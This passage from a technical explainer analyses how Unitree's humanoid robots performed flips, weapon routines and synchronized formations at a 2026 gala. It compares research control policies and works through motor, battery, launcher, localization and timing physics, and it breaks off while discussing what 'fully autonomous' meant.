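This is a strong result for one policy, although the group names make some moves sound harder than they are. The "flips" include a forward roll and a backward roll, and the "handsprings" include a crawl. Wang and colleagues did not test other methods on the real robot, so they showed an advantage over those methods only in simulation.

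Most failures happened on hard landings, when the motors drew too much current or the battery's voltage dropped. The same motions worked reliably in simulation, so the remaining gap between simulation and the real robot came from how the motors and battery were modeled, not from the robot's balance.

A live show would need a higher success rate. If 24 robots each attempted one move with an independent 91 percent chance of success, all of them would succeed only about one time in ten. Unitree had about three months to fine-tune its models for a fixed set of moves, which may have made them much more reliable than a general-purpose policy. OmniXtreme also has no information about where the robot is on the floor, which the gala required, and its tests didn't include the weapons or partners used in the gala.

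Wang and colleagues added the parts of the correction one at a time and tested each version on the robot. Without any of them, flips and breakdancing were unstable and acrobatics failed consistently. Realistic motor limits alone made flips stable. Breakdancing, in which hands and feet touch the floor in quick succession, also needed the wider variation in simulated physics. Acrobatics became stable only with the penalty on braking power, because without it the motors' protection kept triggering on landing.

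These results make physical sense, but they are coarse. Wang and colleagues rated each version only as stable, unstable or failing, and didn't report how many trials they ran. They also always added the parts in the same order, so the test can't show whether the braking penalty alone would have been enough.

### Can one policy learn many moves without losing the hardest?

OmniXtreme's results suggest that it can, at least for moves in its library. Other groups have approached the problem from different sides.

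BeyondMimic can train a policy on a single reference, and some of these references are three minutes long and contain many different moves. Liao and colleagues' G1 turned two cartwheels in a row and jumped with a 360-degree spin, although they reported no success rates for the real robot. They also combined several policies into one that can steer around obstacles, but they trained it on walking motions and found that it had trouble switching between very different skills. When Wang and colleagues used BeyondMimic's method to train one policy on their whole library, it performed worst in their comparison, scoring 79.45 percent on the extreme motions.

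Nvidia's *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained one policy on more than 100 million frames of human movement, using 128 graphics processors for a week. In simulation, the policy completed 98.5 percent of motions from categories absent from its training. On a real G1, it completed 123 of 124 sequences, with one attempt at each. More data, larger networks and more computation all improved the results.

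SONIC's breadth does not extend to the hardest moves. Its training data included some 50,000 combat clips, but the two test sets that Luo and colleagues held back from the same collection contained none, so its high scores are weak evidence of how well it performs kung fu. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may lose its balance in very dynamic motions. Lei and colleagues tested SONIC in simulation on seven of their martial arts clips. It succeeded in five of six attempts each at a running strike and a long Tai Chi sequence, but failed all six at the backflip and every attempt at a hand-supported flip, a 720-degree spin in the air and a series of high kicks.

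Lei and colleagues' method, KungfuAthleteBot, succeeded in all six attempts at each of the seven clips. The comparison with SONIC is uneven, because KungfuAthleteBot had been trained on these motions and SONIC had not. It is also unclear whether one policy learned all seven. Lei and colleagues did train a single policy both to follow a motion and to get up after a fall. The robot was stable on its feet again after 0.7 seconds on average, then resumed its routine. Learning both skills slowed training, and the Tai Chi sequence took about 16,000 rounds instead of 2,500. They give no success rate for flips on a real robot.

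Extreme-RGMT is the most direct test of the question. Ma and colleagues first trained a general policy on about three hours of movement, then sorted the clips by how well the policy performed them. It had mastered 2.82 hours, and the other 0.28 hours contained the most violent motions. In the next stage, 80 percent of the simulated robots practised the difficult clips. The other 20 percent rehearsed the mastered ones, and the training penalized any departure from the commands the old policy would have given. The software also reused the most successful parts of attempts at difficult moves, because good landings are rare at first.

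The table shows success rates in simulation on two sets of very dynamic motions. Both contain the same kinds of move, but the clean set, released with OmniXtreme, uses carefully processed reference motions. The rough set comes from recordings that Ma and colleagues fitted to the robot without that processing.

| Policy | Clean references | Rough references |
|---|---|---|
| General policy, before the difficult clips | 21.42% | 18.18% |
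| Same policy after plain fine-tuning on them | 71.43% | 54.55% |
| OmniXtreme | 100% | 36.16% |
| Complete Extreme-RGMT | 100% | 90.91% |

Plain fine-tuning helped with the difficult moves but made the policy markedly worse at ordinary ones. Rehearsal, in which the policy keeps practising the ordinary moves while it learns the difficult ones, prevented this. The complete policy's success rate on ordinary moves rose slightly, from 99.54 to 99.76 percent, though the errors in its movements also grew slightly.

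The wide gap on the rough references calls for some caution because Ma and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and the rough set may contain only eleven motions, since several of the percentages are exact elevenths. Weakness on rough references would also have mattered little at the gala, because Unitree had months to clean up its references.

On a real G1, Extreme-RGMT succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts at four recorded acrobatic moves. The robot also copied flips and twisting jumps live from a person in a sensor suit, succeeding in 17 of 20 attempts. These moves were not in the training data, so the policy can go somewhat beyond what it has practised. The live test also shows that a robot's flip does not prove that no human is controlling it. Ma and colleagues expect poor results on moves with unfamiliar timing or coordination. Their robot also drifts from its place over a long routine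 because the policy does not use the robot's position in the room.

### Which design choices matter

The methods in these comparisons differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why one beats another. In July 2026, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman published a more controlled study. They trained a standard policy on 11,151 motions, changed one feature at a time and tested every version on 1,024 other motions in simulation. Repeating the training with a different random start gave similar trends.

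The policy's record of the previous ten steps, or 0.2 seconds, mattered most. Without it, errors in the position and orientation of the robot's base rose by 38 to 50 percent. Doubling the record to 20 steps did not consistently improve the results. Giving the policy the speed of each joint in the reference, as well as its angle, also helped. Without the speeds, the average errors rose by 7 to 15 percent.

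Other choices made less difference than their popularity suggests. Many laboratories first train a "teacher" policy on perfect information from the simulation, then use it to guide the robot's policy. In this study, this extra stage reduced some errors by 3 to 8 percent and increased another by 8 percent. The result is consistent with OmniXtreme, which uses experts to keep competing moves apart, because the teacher in this study covered all the motions itself.

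Stiffer joints did not clearly improve tracking, but they raised peak torque in simulation by 13 percent over the whole body and by 41 percent in the upper body. In a crouch on a real G1, they raised the peak from 54.5 to 75.2 newton-metres. This is a good reason to use soft joints in a robot whose motors already work near their limits during a flip.

Every version completed all 1,024 test motions without a fall, because the set consisted of moderate movements such as walking, dancing and stretching. The study therefore shows what makes a robot more accurate, but not what keeps it from falling during a backflip. OmniXtreme's trials on the real robot are better evidence about falls, and they suggest that realistic motor limits and softer landings help prevent them.

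Training the policy with random forces pulling at the robot's hands made almost no difference in these tests but a large difference on the real robot. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained a version this way, then hung weights from the right hand of a G1. With 4 kg, the robot's elbow moved by 15.5 degrees under the standard policy and by 6.6 degrees under the one trained with the forces.

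## Motors, the launch platform, hands and weapons

When OmniXtreme failed on a real G1, it was usually because a hard landing overloaded the motors or the battery. The robots at the gala faced the same limits, and a launcher helped them with the highest flips.

### What a flip demands of a leg

Each joint of a G1 combines an electric motor with a gearbox. The motor spins fast but produces little torque, and the gears trade speed for torque. Doubling the gear ratio doubles the torque at the joint and halves its top speed. It also quadruples the resistance that the motor's rotor adds when the joint speeds up or slows down, which limits how far a designer can raise the ratio to get more torque.

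A take-off needs torque and speed together. In *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications*, Huang, Dong and Zhao (2026) simulated a G1 and recorded the load on its knees and on the hip joints that swing the legs forward. Fast walking required up to 103 newton-metres and 16.6 radians per second. A jump required up to 139 newton-metres and 20.1 radians per second, though not necessarily at the same instant. The commercial G1's knee produces at most 90 newton-metres in the basic version and 120 in the EDU version, according to the supplier Weston Robot. The simulated jump therefore required more torque than either version can produce, which is the kind of error that OmniXtreme's realistic motor limits were meant to prevent.

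Torque falls at high speed because a spinning motor also works as a generator. It produces a voltage that opposes the battery's, leaving less voltage to drive current through the windings, and torque is roughly proportional to current. The battery's voltage also sags when the motors draw a lot of current at once, which reduces the available torque further.

That current can be roughly estimated from battery and motor figures. According to Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025), the G1's 13-cell battery stores 421 watt-hours. Its capacity of 9 ampere-hours implies about 47 volts, and two hours of operation imply an average draw of about 210 watts. In the motor model that Wang and colleagues used, a knee turning at 14.5 radians per second with 111 newton-metres of torque delivers about 1,600 watts. Two knees therefore need 3,200 watts, or nearly 70 amperes, before counting losses and the other joints.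 The battery has to supply this power for only a fraction of a second, although it could sustain 3,200 watts for eight minutes before it was empty.

A motor's heating rate grows with the square of the current, so a motor producing 100 newton-metres heats its windings about sixteen times as fast as one producing 25. A single flip is over before the motors can warm up much, but heat can build up over a day of rehearsals. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) loaded a Unitree A1 robot dog with 3 kg and made it walk. Its overheating protection stopped it within about seven minutes. With a policy trained to limit motor temperatures, it walked for more than 27 minutes and followed commands about as well.

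The hottest motor limits how long a robot can keep moving. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) found that walking concentrates heat in a few joints, which overheat long before the battery runs out. Working with another Unitree robot dog, the Go2, they trained a policy to spread the heat among the joints. The same physics of motor heating applies to the G1, but the times measured in these experiments do not, since neither involved a humanoid.

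### The gala robots and the G1 on sale

Live Science, citing a technical post by Unitree, reported that the company's engineers upgraded the motors for the gala, raised the power density of those in the main joints and made the limbs sturdier. *Beyond the Performance* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, also describes the gala G1s as more advanced models. Neither Live Science nor IDC gives a figure for torque or power.

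Huanqiu's *宇树科技:Unitree G1涉及灵巧手、128线3D激光雷达等技术* (2026), a short Chinese news item, also mentions a 128-line LiDAR and version 2.0 of a system that manages energy across the whole body. The table compares these details with the standard G1, using Weston Robot's torque figures and two Unitree brochures, the one cited above and a Chinese one (Unitree, 2025).

| | G1 on sale | G1 at the gala |
|---|---|---|
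| Maximum knee torque | 90 N·m, or 120 N·m in the EDU version | upgraded motors, no published figure |
| Top speed | 2 m/s | 4 m/s |
| LiDAR | Livox Mid-360 | 128-line 3D LiDAR |
| Hands | none on the basic model, three-fingered Dex3-1 as an option | newly developed hands |
| Battery | 421 Wh, about 2 hours | new energy management, no published capacity |

The doubled speed does not prove that the motors were twice as strong, because a brochure may list a cautious limit for customers, and a better control policy can get more speed from the same legs. A better motor also does not increase jump height in proportion. Huang and colleagues built a joint motor with about 60 percent more torque per kilogram than a widely used commercial one, but it increased jump height by only 12 percent when run at twice its rated torque on a test leg.

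Five months after the gala, a Unitree product sheet (2026) still listed the same weight and battery life for the G1. Nothing published by then suggested that the standard model had received the stage version's motors.

### The launch platform

In the interview that Geopolitechs translated, Wang Xingxing compared the custom-built launchers to the equipment that human acrobats use. Unitree does not appear to have explained whether springs, compressed air or something else drove them.

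The physics of a high jump is simple enough to work out. Suppose the launcher sends a 35 kg robot up so that its centre of mass rises 2 metres, and ignore air resistance:

launch speed = √(2 × 9.81 × 2) ≈ 6.3 metres per second

time in the air = 2 × 6.3 / 9.81 ≈ 1.3 seconds

energy = 35 × 9.81 × 2 ≈ 690 joules

The time assumes that the robot lands at the height from which it took off.

Wang's "two to three metres" may refer to how far the robot rises, and Unitree's "over 3 metres" to how high its topmost point gets. A standing G1's centre of mass is probably about 0.7 metres above the floor, so a rise of 2 metres, as in this example, takes it to 2.7 metres. The head or feet of a stretched-out robot reach about 0.6 metres higher, to 3.3 metres. The two figures may also just describe different flips.

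A G1 could hardly have done this with its legs alone. If it pushed off over 30 cm, it would have about a tenth of a second to reach 6.3 metres per second, so its legs would have to deliver about 8,000 watts on average. That is two and a half times what both knees can deliver in Wang and colleagues' model. The hips and ankles would help, and the gala motors were stronger by an unknown amount, but the launcher almost certainly supplied most of the energy.

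The extra height also gave the robot more time to turn. A jump half a metre high lasts 0.64 seconds, so a full somersault requires about 1.6 turns per second. A jump 2 metres high lasts twice as long, so half that rate is enough.

The robot still had to control its take-off. If its knees gave way under the push, they would absorb energy meant for the jump, and a launch tilted by only 5 degrees would carry the robot about 70 cm to one side. Once in the air, it could turn faster by tucking in its limbs or slower by stretching them out, but it could not change its path or angular momentum because it had nothing to push against.

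The launcher made the landing harder. A robot that has risen 2 metres comes down at 6.3 metres per second with the same 690 joules. If both knees braked with a steady 111 newton-metres, they would have to bend through 178 degrees to absorb that energy, but a G1's knee bends through only 165 degrees, according to Unitree's brochure. The hips, ankles, frame and shoe soles therefore have to take a good part of the impact, which makes the sturdier limbs as relevant to this stunt as the stronger motors.

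Wang told the state broadcaster that his team ran "hundreds of millions" of iterations in simulation before fine-tuning the move on real robots. The amount of practice depends on what counts as an iteration. A hundred million control steps at 50 per second would take 23 days, while a hundred million complete attempts of three seconds each would take more than nine years. Either is feasible when simulations run in parallel.

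### Why a staff or a nunchuck is hard to swing

When a robot swings a staff, an equal and opposite torque acts on the robot, which must resist it to stay balanced. In a downward chop, this torque tips the robot backwards. A robot holding a 1.5-metre, half-kilogram staff at one end needs a torque of about 19 newton-metres to bring it from rest to 10 radians per second in a fifth of a second. The staff's length and weight are assumptions, not measurements of the gala props.

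About 34 newton-metres of torque is enough to tip over a 35 kg robot if its feet are 20 cm long and its weight is centred over them, so the chop uses more than half of the margin. The robot can lean or step to compensate, but it has to start in time. Holding the same staff in the middle reduces the torque to about 5 newton-metres, which is one reason twirling a staff can be easier on balance than striking with it.

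Sparring adds forces that no one can predict exactly, because a pupil may hit the staff slightly earlier or harder than in rehearsal. CGTN credits the robots' steady grip in these scenes to "compliant control", which generally means that a joint gives way under a push and then returns, like the soft springs in the torque formula for a backflip. A stiff arm would pass more of the blow to the trunk and feet.

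The robot holds only one of a nunchuck's two sticks. The cord can only pull on the other stick, so the robot has to steer it by moving its hand at the right moment. If the free stick weighs 150 grams and circles at two turns per second, 40 cm from the hand, it pulls outward with about 9.5 newtons, more than six times its weight. The direction of the pull changes constantly.

A Unitree technician told Chen and colleagues that the hard part was sensing the state of the weapon and any outside disturbance in real time and adapting to both. Unitree therefore built physical models of the weapons and used reinforcement learning to train the robots with them in simulation. This lets the policy learn to prepare the body for a swing.

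The technician's account is brief and no published test supports it, but the method is plausible. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's G1 held a weight much more steadily after training with random forces on its hands. A model of the actual weapon should help further, since a staff exerts forces in a pattern the policy can learn. The technician did not explain how the robots sensed the weapons. A policy can infer much about the weapon from how its joints lag behind their targets, so the robots may not have needed cameras for this.

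### What the new hands did

In the 2025 dance, the robots did not need to grip anything because each arm ended in a mechanism that could do only the handkerchief trick. A Unitree representative told CGTN (2025) that the mechanism had two motors, one to keep the handkerchief spinning and the other to throw it out and draw it back.

The hands Unitree developed for 2026 could grip, catch and twirl a staff, and switch between weapons. Catching is harder than gripping firmly because the fingers have to close at the right moment and the arm suddenly has to stop a moving object and carry its weight.

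The Zhihu user whose analysis Xiong translated noticed that the small robots kept their fists closed throughout, so viewers could not easily tell whether their fingers could move separately. According to Xiong, a training video Unitree released later shows fingers with many joints rather than simple clamps. The H2 held its sword in its right hand, while its left hand stayed flat and looked like a fixed part. Unitree has not published the number of joints or the grip strength of the hands used on stage, or said whether they have touch sensors.

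Even a hand with many joints may use few of its abilities in a staff routine. Wang He, the founder of Galbot, whose robot rolled walnuts in its hand at the same gala, told Chen and colleagues that many five-fingered hands still work like one large clamp. In his view, real dexterity begins when the fingers turn an object within the hand. He has a product to sell, but the distinction is useful. Catching and gripping a staff takes good timing and a firm hold, and the wrist and arm can do most of the twirling.

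The engineers also knew the props in advance. A staff's length, weight and thickness stay the same, so engineers can include them in the simulation. A robot that picks up an unfamiliar carton has to find out whether it is full, where its weight lies and how hard it can squeeze without crushing the cardboard. CGTN wrote that the technique behind the staff scenes also applies to precision assembly and work in the home. The technique may well help a robot's arm yield safely when someone bumps into it, but the robots in the staff scenes did not have to work out how to grip an unfamiliar object.

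Liu Shaoshan, who directs the embodied intelligence centre at a research institute in Shenzhen, made a similar point to Chen and colleagues. He said controlled conditions and repeated tuning can give a show a high success rate. Most of the value of human work comes from the hands, he said, and robots will become useful when touch, force control and decision-making work together reliably and cheaply.

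### The faster robots that followed

Unitree's robot legs improved quickly after the gala. In April 2026 the company announced that an H1 had reached 10 metres per second during a 100-metre sprint test. CnTechPost's *Unitree robot hits 10 m/s to break world record* (2026) gives the robot's weight as about 62 kg. The H1 in Unitree's catalogue weighs about 47 kg, so the robot in the test was probably modified. The catalogue H1's knees are rated at about 360 newton-metres, three times the torque of the G1 EDU's knees, though the whole robot weighs only a third more.

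*Humanoid Robots Are Getting Faster* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that a timing device beside the track showed 10.1 metres per second as the robot passed, and that Unitree acknowledged a possible margin of error. The sprinter Usain Bolt averaged 10.44 metres per second over his world-record 100 metres, including the start, and peaked at about 12.42. CnTechPost mistook the average for his "peak speed" when it put the robot just behind him.

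In August Unitree presented a new humanoid, nicknamed "Superman", with a claimed top speed of 12.66 metres per second, which would be 2 percent above Usain Bolt's peak. According to TechSpot (2026), the company developed it in just over three months, and it ran as if it were always about to fall forward. The speed figure came from Unitree's own video and was not independently verified. It is also a brief top speed, so it doesn't show how fast the robot could run 100 metres.

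Within a week, a robot beat Bolt's record for the 100 metres at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, as McCambridge (2026) reported in *Robots impress at China's World Humanoid Robot Games*. A timed race is stronger evidence than a peak reading because the time includes the slow first strides. The result shows that a humanoid can outrun the fastest human over that distance, but it does not confirm the 12.66 metres per second in Unitree's video.

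Yicai reported that "Superman" also jumped to a height of two metres from a standing start, about 30 cm above the human record. Human records of that size are for jumps onto a raised platform, in which athletes pull up their legs, so the robot's centre of mass may have risen by much less than two metres. It jumped from the ground, whereas six months earlier Unitree's G1s had needed a launcher for their highest flips.

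## How 24 robots kept their places and kept time

A robot can land every flip and still finish its routine half a metre from its mark. In a group of 24, an error that large spoils the formation and can put one robot in the path of another, or of a child. Unitree has described its solution only in interviews and a few paragraphs of its press release, but several research groups have published their own solutions to the same problem, often tested on a G1.

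### How small errors become drift

Joint angles determine a robot's posture but not its place on the floor. If a G1's foot slips back 2 cm as it pushes off, every joint can still follow its reference exactly, but the robot ends the step 2 cm short and starts the next one from there.

Sometimes a robot also has to take an unplanned step to stay upright, and that step can move it off course. When four full-size Kuavo robots danced for four minutes at a Beijing technology forum in 2025, the controller predicted each robot's motion and moved the next foothold if balance required it (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Whole-Body Dancing with Humanoid Robots*).

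Like OmniXtreme, many motion-tracking policies can't make up the lost distance because they have no information about it. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for the G1 that receives the speeds in the reference motion but no position on the floor. A robot with this policy tries to run at the right speed, but if it is too slow for a second, it doesn't catch up. Its movements can look right while it drifts off its intended path, a problem that *GLoRI* (2026), a paper on whole-body control, also describes.

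To see how fast drift builds up, assume that every move leaves the robot 2 cm too far forward, plus or minus a random 5 cm. These are illustrative values, not measurements from the gala. Random errors partly cancel, so they grow only with the square root of the number of moves, *n*:

typical error = √((2n)² + (5√n)²)

A robot that knows its position can remove part of the error during the next move. If it removes 80 percent, a fifth carries over:

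new error = 0.2 × old error + 2 cm ± 5 cm

| Moves | Typical error without correction | Typical error with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| 5 | 15 cm | 6 cm |
| 20 | 46 cm | 6 cm |
| 40 | 86 cm | 6 cm |

With correction, the error stops growing, however long the routine lasts. This assumes the robot knows its position perfectly. If its estimate is off by a random 5 cm each time, the error levels off at about 7 cm.

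Errors in direction can be more serious, because every later run starts at the wrong angle. During the Airflare, the robot turns seven and a half times, or 2,700 degrees. If its gyroscope, which measures turning speed, reads half a percent low, the robot's estimate of its direction is off by 13.5 degrees, and a 6-metre run ends 1.4 metres to one side.

### How a robot finds its position

A humanoid usually locates itself by predicting where it is and then correcting that prediction. *KILVO* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind and reports tests on several humanoids.

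The prediction comes from proprioception. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure how the body has moved since the last estimate. The software also works out which foot is on the ground, assumes that foot is still, and uses the joint angles to calculate how far the body has moved relative to it. KILVO updates its estimate this way 1,000 times a second.

These sensors detect gravity, which gives the robot the direction of down but not its position in the room or the direction it faces. Laser scans correct the estimates of both, ten times a second in KILVO. The software uses the predicted position to place the scanned points on a map of the flat surfaces around the robot. If the points from a wall appear 10 cm behind the wall on the map, the prediction is probably off by about 10 cm, and the software shifts its estimate until the points match the map.

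Since the laser is not exact either, the software gives more weight to whichever source is less uncertain. Suppose the prediction puts the robot 3.00 metres from the edge of the stage, give or take 10 cm, and the laser puts it at 3.20 metres, give or take 5 cm:

weight of the laser = 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8

new position = 3.00 + 0.8 × (3.20 − 3.00) = 3.16 metres

The new estimate has an uncertainty of about 4.5 cm, less than either source alone. It becomes the starting point for the next prediction.

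*Learning Wheel Motion Uncertainty for Degeneracy-Aware LiDAR-Inertial Odometry on Quadrupedal Wheel-Legged Robots* (2026) reports four runs in which a four-legged robot with wheels slipped on plastic, dragged against a tether or was kicked. Its typical position error was 0.64 to 1.44 metres without laser corrections and 0.06 to 0.22 metres with them. The robot is a poor guide to the size of a G1's errors, but slipping distorts both machines' position estimates in the same way.

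### How far off a running G1 can be

*Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, November 2026) provides better evidence about the G1 itself. The team had entered one in the World Humanoid Robot Games in August. The speed estimate supplied with the robot failed when the robot ran. The estimate reversed sign during part of every step, so the position calculated from it advanced at only about 1 metre per second. The team suspects that the software kept treating a foot as planted after it had left the ground.

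They therefore wrote their own software, which relied mainly on the planted foot and switched to the inertial sensors alone while both feet were in the air. On a 400-metre practice lap, it measured 377 metres. At the Games it measured about 90 percent of the expected distance, although deviations from the ideal line and heading errors also affected that figure.

On a 6-metre run across a stage, errors of 6 to 10 percent would be about 35 to 60 cm. Calibration could probably remove much of this error, because three laps in the same race differed by only about 1 percent. Even so, a robot that estimated its position from its leg movements alone would soon miss its marks.

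This accuracy was sufficient for the race because a camera kept the robot in its lane, but the camera could also fail. Before a 400-metre semifinal, the lane detection looked abnormal, and the robot then ran diagonally across its lane and fell about five seconds after the start.

### Why flips defeat ordinary methods

During a flip, the robot has no foot on the ground to use as a fixed point, so it has to calculate its path through the air from its speed at take-off. If a launcher sends a robot up at 6.3 metres per second, an error of one degree in the estimated tilt adds a false sideways speed of 0.11 metres per second. After 1.3 seconds in the air, the position estimate is off by 14 cm.

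Laser scans are also harder to use during a somersault. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) reports that the LiDAR on a standard G1 scans seven times per second. In a somersault at 1.6 turns per second, the robot rotates by about 80 degrees between scans, so the points in a single scan come from very different angles. The software needs data from the body's motion sensors to correct for this rotation before it can compare the points with the map.

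The G1's neck adds another error. No motor holds it firmly, so violent movements shake the head, where the LiDAR sits. *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking* (2026) describes a correction that compares readings from the motion sensors in the LiDAR and the torso. Without such a correction, one degree of head tilt shifts the measured position of a point 10 metres away by 17 cm.

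The landing then jolts every sensor. Gao and colleagues' software compares the leg readings with their normal pattern and gives them less weight when an impact distorts them. If a sensor stops sending data, the software continues with the others.

Unitree says its "AI fusion localization algorithm" keeps the robots from losing track of their position or drifting during flips. According to the company, AI processes the proprioceptive data, and the algorithm combines the result with 3D LiDAR data "hundreds of times per second". Unitree does not explain what the AI computes. It may be a neural network that estimates the body's speed from its recent movements, even when no foot is on the ground. *Rhythm* (2026), a study of paired G1s, includes such an estimate in its policy.

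A system can reach the quoted rate without completing hundreds of laser scans per second. KILVO produces 1,000 estimates a second from ten scans, and other software processes laser points as they arrive instead of waiting for a full scan. The gala robots also carried a different LiDAR, which may have scanned faster than the standard one. At seven scans per second, a robot running at 4 metres per second covers 57 cm between scans, so proprioception has to be accurate enough to track its position over that distance.

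The stage was difficult for laser sensing. Parts of the floor rose and sank, dozens of children blocked the view, and glass can reflect a laser pulse away or let it through. Walls and fixed equipment would have been more reliable references. The technical team's three-dimensional model of the stage could have served as the robots' map, but there is no published confirmation that it did. Unitree claimed "precise localization" but has not published the robots' position errors.

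### From a position estimate to a corrected step

The policy still has to use the estimate. It can receive the difference between where the robot is and where the reference motion puts it, then lengthen a step or turn slightly to reduce it. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each movement influences the next command.

In *CLOT* (February 2026), Zhu, Cai and colleagues measured the benefit of position feedback. CLOT is a teleoperation system in which a humanoid copies a person's movements. On a simulated G1, its error in the position of the body parts in the room was about 90 times smaller than that of TWIST2, an earlier system without this feedback. Measured relative to the robot's own body, the error was only about six times smaller. TWIST2 was therefore much better at holding the right posture than at staying in the right place. Feedback may not account for the whole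 gap between the systems, because they also differ in their training data and networks.

Feedback can also make a robot lurch. When Zhu and colleagues simply rewarded the policy for keeping the robot in the right place, it learned abrupt and potentially unsafe corrections. They fixed this by sometimes giving it a target from later in the motion during training, while still scoring it against the current target. The policy then learned to correct the robot's position smoothly. On Adam Pro, a real full-size humanoid, the errors stayed low throughout a 30-minute session. However, cameras around the room tracked markers on that robot, so the experiment doesn't show that an onboard laser would have been accurate enough.

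*Rhythm* comes closer to the conditions at the gala. Its two real G1s located themselves with lasers and a map made in advance, then sent each other their positions by radio. Over ten trials of a greeting routine with nine planned contacts, robots that each followed their own motion made 11 of the 90 contacts, while robots using the full method made 74. The paper attributes the failures to accumulated drift. The full method also trained the robots to interact, so better localization probably explains only part of the improvement.

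Unitree's fine-tuned policies could correct a robot's position mid-move. Correcting it only between moves would take extra steps, which the audience would see.

### Cluster control

Every robot also has to reach its place at the right moment. If two robots cross the same spot half a second apart at 4 metres per second, there are 2 metres between them. If the first is a tenth of a second late, the gap shrinks to 1.6 metres.

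In its press release, Unitree credits a "high-concurrency cluster control system" with synchronizing dozens of robots in real time. A company technician told Chen and colleagues that the system automated the whole process, from choreography and formation design to live scheduling. Neither account explains how the system works, but a group performance like this one needs most of the parts in the table.

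| Part | Purpose | Evidence for the gala |
|---|---|---|
| Planned paths | give each robot a route and an arrival time | the technician describes automated formation design |
| Central scheduling | coordinates the robots during the act | the technician and the press release both describe it |
| Shared clock | lets all robots follow the same schedule | inferred from the synchronization |
| Music cues | tie the schedule to the beat | Unitree's team fitted the moves to the music, but how the robots received a cue is unknown |
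| Onboard correction | keeps each robot balanced and in place | the press release describes it |
| Local 5G-A network | carries messages quickly | IDC mentions it without giving a source |

The simplest design would store the whole routine on each robot and send a common start signal. Each robot would then look up its movement for the current time and make its own corrections. An electronic signal would work better than microphones because sound takes nearly 60 milliseconds to travel 20 metres, so robots at opposite ends of the stage would hear the beat at different times.

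Clocks drift too. An ordinary quartz clock might gain or lose 15 milliseconds in five minutes. In *Rhythm*, the robots prevent this by telling each other how far they have got in the routine, a quantity called the phase, φ. Each one then adjusts its pace:

pace = 1 + k(φ_partner − φ_own)

The number *k* sets how strongly a robot reacts. Suppose *k* is 0.5 per second and one robot is 0.1 seconds behind another. The robot that is behind speeds up by 5 percent, and the other slows down by the same percentage. After three seconds, the gap has shrunk to about 5 milliseconds, without a visible jump in either robot's movement. Unitree may have used a similar method, or it may have set all the clocks from one central signal.

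A later performance supports the idea that the gala robots followed a stored routine. A Global Times report, reposted in the forum thread *2026 Year of the Horse*, describes 49 Unitree robots moving in unison at the Temple of Heaven in Beijing. A Unitree representative said they used the same cluster control platform as at the gala. According to staff, the robots followed pre-programmed instructions without remote manual control and regained their balance on their own after a bad landing.

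The evidence that the robots used a 5G-Advanced (5G-A) network, an upgraded form of 5G, is much weaker. IDC first wrote that local 5G-A networks "likely played a key role", then treated their use as a fact later in the same article. A fast network would help a central computer change the schedule during the act, but robots with stored routines and good clocks could manage with a much less capable one. Their balance should not depend on a network, since a short interruption could then make them fall.

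### Milliseconds, hundredths or tenths of a second

People at Unitree have described the timing with three different degrees of precision. They probably refer to different things.

| Stated precision | Who gave it | Distance covered at 4 m/s | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | the technician interviewed by Chen and colleagues | 4 mm in one millisecond | agreement between clocks or commands |
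| Hundredths of a second | Wang Xingxing | 4 cm in one hundredth | timing of individual movements |
| Tenths of a second | Lian Yingying of Unitree's team | 40 cm in one tenth | adjustments to the choreography |

Wang told Cheng Yu of China Daily that every movement had to be timed "to within hundredths of a second", which describes the precision required rather than the precision the robots achieved.

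The claim of millisecond synchronization is believable for electronic signals but not for the robots' movements. A typical G1 control policy sends commands 20 milliseconds apart, and a robot running at top speed covers 8 cm in that time. Friction and small differences in balance add further delays, which could explain the uneven landings in the group backflip even if the clocks matched perfectly. Television footage can't measure timing to the millisecond, because at 50 frames per second, the frames are 20 milliseconds apart.

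Good timing also says little about position. A robot can start a punch exactly on the beat while standing 30 cm from its mark.

### Would the system work in a factory?

Wang expects the group control developed for the gala to transfer to factories. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese institute for the electronics and information industry, made a similar argument to Chen and colleagues, calling the act's martial arts, parkour and group coordination a demanding road test for industrial and emergency work.

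The claim is plausible for moving robots from place to place. A humanoid that can find its position after a flip should be able to find it after a bump in a corridor, and robots in a factory also need routes that don't conflict. Zhu and colleagues' 30-minute test suggests that position feedback can prevent drift for much longer than a stage act. Such coordination is useful but not new to industry, since warehouses already run large fleets of wheeled robots under central scheduling.

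The schedule itself would transfer less well to a factory. On stage, every move has a known length, and the team can rehearse until all the parts fit. In a factory, a jammed box may turn a ten-second job into a two-minute one, and a parked pallet may block a route that was free in the morning. The system then has to reassign jobs and paths continually, and it gains little from making 24 robots move on the same beat. Unitree says its system schedules robots live, but it has not shown what happens when one falls far behind.

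An error of 5 cm hardly matters in a formation, but a robot inserting a plug at a workbench must use its cameras and hands to find the socket much more precisely. Zhong said that robots in unfamiliar homes or shops would have to break down spoken instructions into tasks instead of relying on choreographed sequences. Wang told Cheng Yu that the "brains" of such robots remain a bottleneck. Cluster control may therefore help a factory whose humanoids can already do useful work, but it doesn't give them that ability.

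## What "fully autonomous" meant

Unitree did not define "fully autonomous" in its press release, and the phrase can describe robots with very different abilities. Gizmodo's *Chinese Kung-Fu Robots Put Western Efforts to Shame* described two extremes. In one, Unitree tells intelligent robots to go out and do some martial arts. In the other, engineers program or record every movement beforehand, and nobody controls the robots remotely during the show. The table splits autonomy into four abilities.

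| Meaning of "autonomous" | Example from the act | Evidence for Wu BOT |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody steers the robot in real time | no operator moves it with a stick or a sensor suit | probably true, but no outsider has confirmed it |
| The robot corrects its own balance and position | it lands slightly crooked and takes a step to recover | very likely |
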